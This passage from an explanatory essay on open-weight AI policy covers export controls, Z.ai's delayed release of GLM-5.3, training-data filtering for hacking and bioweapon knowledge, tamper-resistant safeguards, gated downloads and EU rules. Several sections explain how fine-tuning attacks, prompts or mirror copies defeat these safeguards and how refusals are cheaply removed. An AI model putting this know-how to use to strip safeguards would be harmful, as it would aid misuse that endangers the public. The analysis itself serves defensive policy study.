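The timing makes it unlikely that the order prompted the release. AI Beat (2026) reports that paying subscribers had been using GLM-5.2 for about four days when the weights came out, and that Z.ai had already promised the weights for that week. The model was therefore finished by about 13 June, and no company can train and test a model with 753 billion parameters in a day. The order could have moved the release by a few days at most. Z.ai had also been publishing model weights for five years, so a new release in June 2026 fit its usual practice. Showing that the order mattered would require evidence that Z.ai changed its schedule, such as an earlier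 plan with a later release date.

The sequence does show that a substitute was available. A programmer in Germany who lost access to Fable 5 on Friday could download GLM-5.2 the following week, and no American official could take it away. The order may also have drawn more attention to Z.ai. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, recalls that people in AI were still reeling from the restriction at the time. But nobody has published a count of users who switched, so we don't know how many did.

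The substitute, GLM-5.2, was also much weaker. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had made it irrelevant who should have access to Anthropic's best model. That was premature in June, when GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Claude Opus 4.8, which was publicly available, scored 38.1% when CAISI tested it with some safeguards off. A hacker would have wanted GLM-5.2 mainly because nobody could monitor its use or cut off access. GLM-5.3 strengthened Uren's argument two months later.

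### China's draft export list

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps.

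GLM-5.3 and existing Qwen models would therefore stay free to copy, but future models might not be. The draft would give open-source exports a simplified licence, though developers who need one may still have to wait for it. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

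This could affect hobbyists far more than the American rule would have. Most of the new language-model derivatives that Lambert and Brand counted in February 2026 were based on Qwen, so slow licensing in Beijing could delay many of the models hobbyists build on. The ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable, and China's companies have gained a large following by giving models away, so quick licences for almost everyone seem more likely than a halt. Still, the draft would let China's government refuse a release before the model is public, which is the only time a refusal can keep it from everyone.

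### Z.ai's two-week delay

Developers can also hold back a model themselves. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on its own service on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights for about two more weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Meanwhile, it let selected security partners work with the model in controlled settings. Baptista and Chen reported that it planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before.

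The partners could use the time to look for flaws in their own software. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious. But a flaw stays dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it, which often takes longer than two weeks. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders about four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and Fasano and colleagues write that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The lead of closed models over open ones therefore gave defenders far more time than Z.ai's delay did.

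The two weeks changed little for people who downloaded the model afterwards. Anyone with the weights can ignore a rule about verified users, and Z.ai conceded that it would be unable to control how people modified the model. Anthropic's tests suggest that the extra work on safeguards also achieved little. OpenAI and Anthropic also require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models, but they can keep enforcing this because the weights stay on their own computers.

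A delay would be more valuable if the developer used it to find out what an altered model could do. OpenAI tested this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might. The result was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and only slightly better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI went ahead with the release. This kind of test measures the model that misusers will have, but it helps only if the developer is willing to cancel a release when the result is bad.

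### Leaving hacking out of the training data

Moonshot, another Chinese company, tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable of harm by removing cyberattack material from its training data. The removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%.

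The removal doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The score still rose 48 points over the previous model's. It would have risen 57.5 points without the removal, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain.

Much of hacking is programming, so a company that wants to sell a model that programs well cannot leave programming out of the training data. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that the model became better at exploiting them than the company intended. Moonshot's figures also describe its model as released. Someone could train it further on hacking material, and the score of 81% does not measure how much training that would take.

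### Leaving out dangerous biology

Filtering should work better when the danger depends on specialist facts that a model would struggle to infer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material that could help someone make a biological weapon. They flagged suspicious documents by keyword, then used a small AI model to choose which ones to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

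The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests but much worse on questions about dangerous biology. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, the models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Models with safeguards added after training withstood less than a tenth as much. The extra training is itself a modest obstacle, since it takes less than a day on a single data-centre processor, but an attacker would first have to collect the text and know enough biology to choose it.

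O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could use the missing information when the prompt included it. A model connected to a search engine might therefore recover much of what the filter removed. The researchers suggest combining filtering with other safeguards. The models they tested were also small, and a larger one may infer more from the harmless biology in its training data.

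Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) found a smaller effect. Filtering cut a test model's accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so Anthropic describes this as a one-third reduction in accuracy above chance. But the model scored close to chance even without filtering, so the experiment is better evidence that filtering leaves other skills unharmed than that it would make a powerful model safe.

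Filtering can be less durable in models that read genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on such sequences, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training on the sequences of 110 viruses that infect humans made the model better at predicting other viral sequences. But it recovered only part of the ability. On one test of a potentially dangerous skill it scored 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The missing data were easy to find because biologists publish virus sequences for one another to use.

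### Safeguards that resist fine-tuning

Some researchers have tried to protect a model's weights against later changes. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) repeatedly imitated an attacker's fine-tuning during training. After each imitation attack they adjusted the original weights so that the next attack would recover less. The training tries to make this sum as small as possible:

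total loss = dangerous ability after an imitated attack + λ × damage to ordinary ability

λ is the weight the developer gives to keeping the model useful. The researchers tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which withstood attacks of up to 5,000 training steps but lost some general knowledge.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the protection and also examined an earlier method. They found that small changes to an attack, such as different training settings or a new random order for the same examples, could defeat the protection. A developer can simulate only some of the possible attacks, while an attacker can keep trying others on a private copy of the model. Published results are also hard to trust, because a safeguard can look durable until someone tests it slightly differently.

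Filtering has held up better so far because the material was never in the model to be recovered. But the developer has to decide what to leave out before spending millions on training, and can correct an oversight only by starting again. Neither approach would help much with refusals that depend on the user's purpose, because a model that can write an honest business email has nearly everything it needs to write a fraudulent one.

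### Gated downloads and European duties

Gated downloads are the closest equivalent to drone registration for open models. Hugging Face lets a model's owner require people to log in, share their username and email address, and accept conditions before downloading the files. The owner can approve requests automatically or one by one. Meta gates Llama this way, though its stricter gate for the original LLaMA failed within about a week.

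A gate makes the first recipient identifiable, but it doesn't control later copies. Other accounts offer copies of gated Llama models without a form, and Ollama lets people download them without an account. An email address also proves little about who someone is. Like a drone's registration number, a gate mainly affects people who were already willing to follow the rules. It might deter a company employee who doesn't want to break a licence, or delay someone who doesn't know about the copies.

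The European Union's AI Act can place duties on people who modify a general-purpose model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines limit this to large modifications, generally those that take more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Those modifiers have to document the change and have a copyright policy, among other things. If the modifier doesn't know how much computing the original took, the lowest threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²².

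Hobbyists use far less computing than this. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 1/70,000 of the lowest threshold. The Commission had good reason not to require paperwork from everyone who teaches a model a new writing style. But a threshold based on computing also exempts the modification that worries governments most, removing a model's refusals, because that takes very little computing too.
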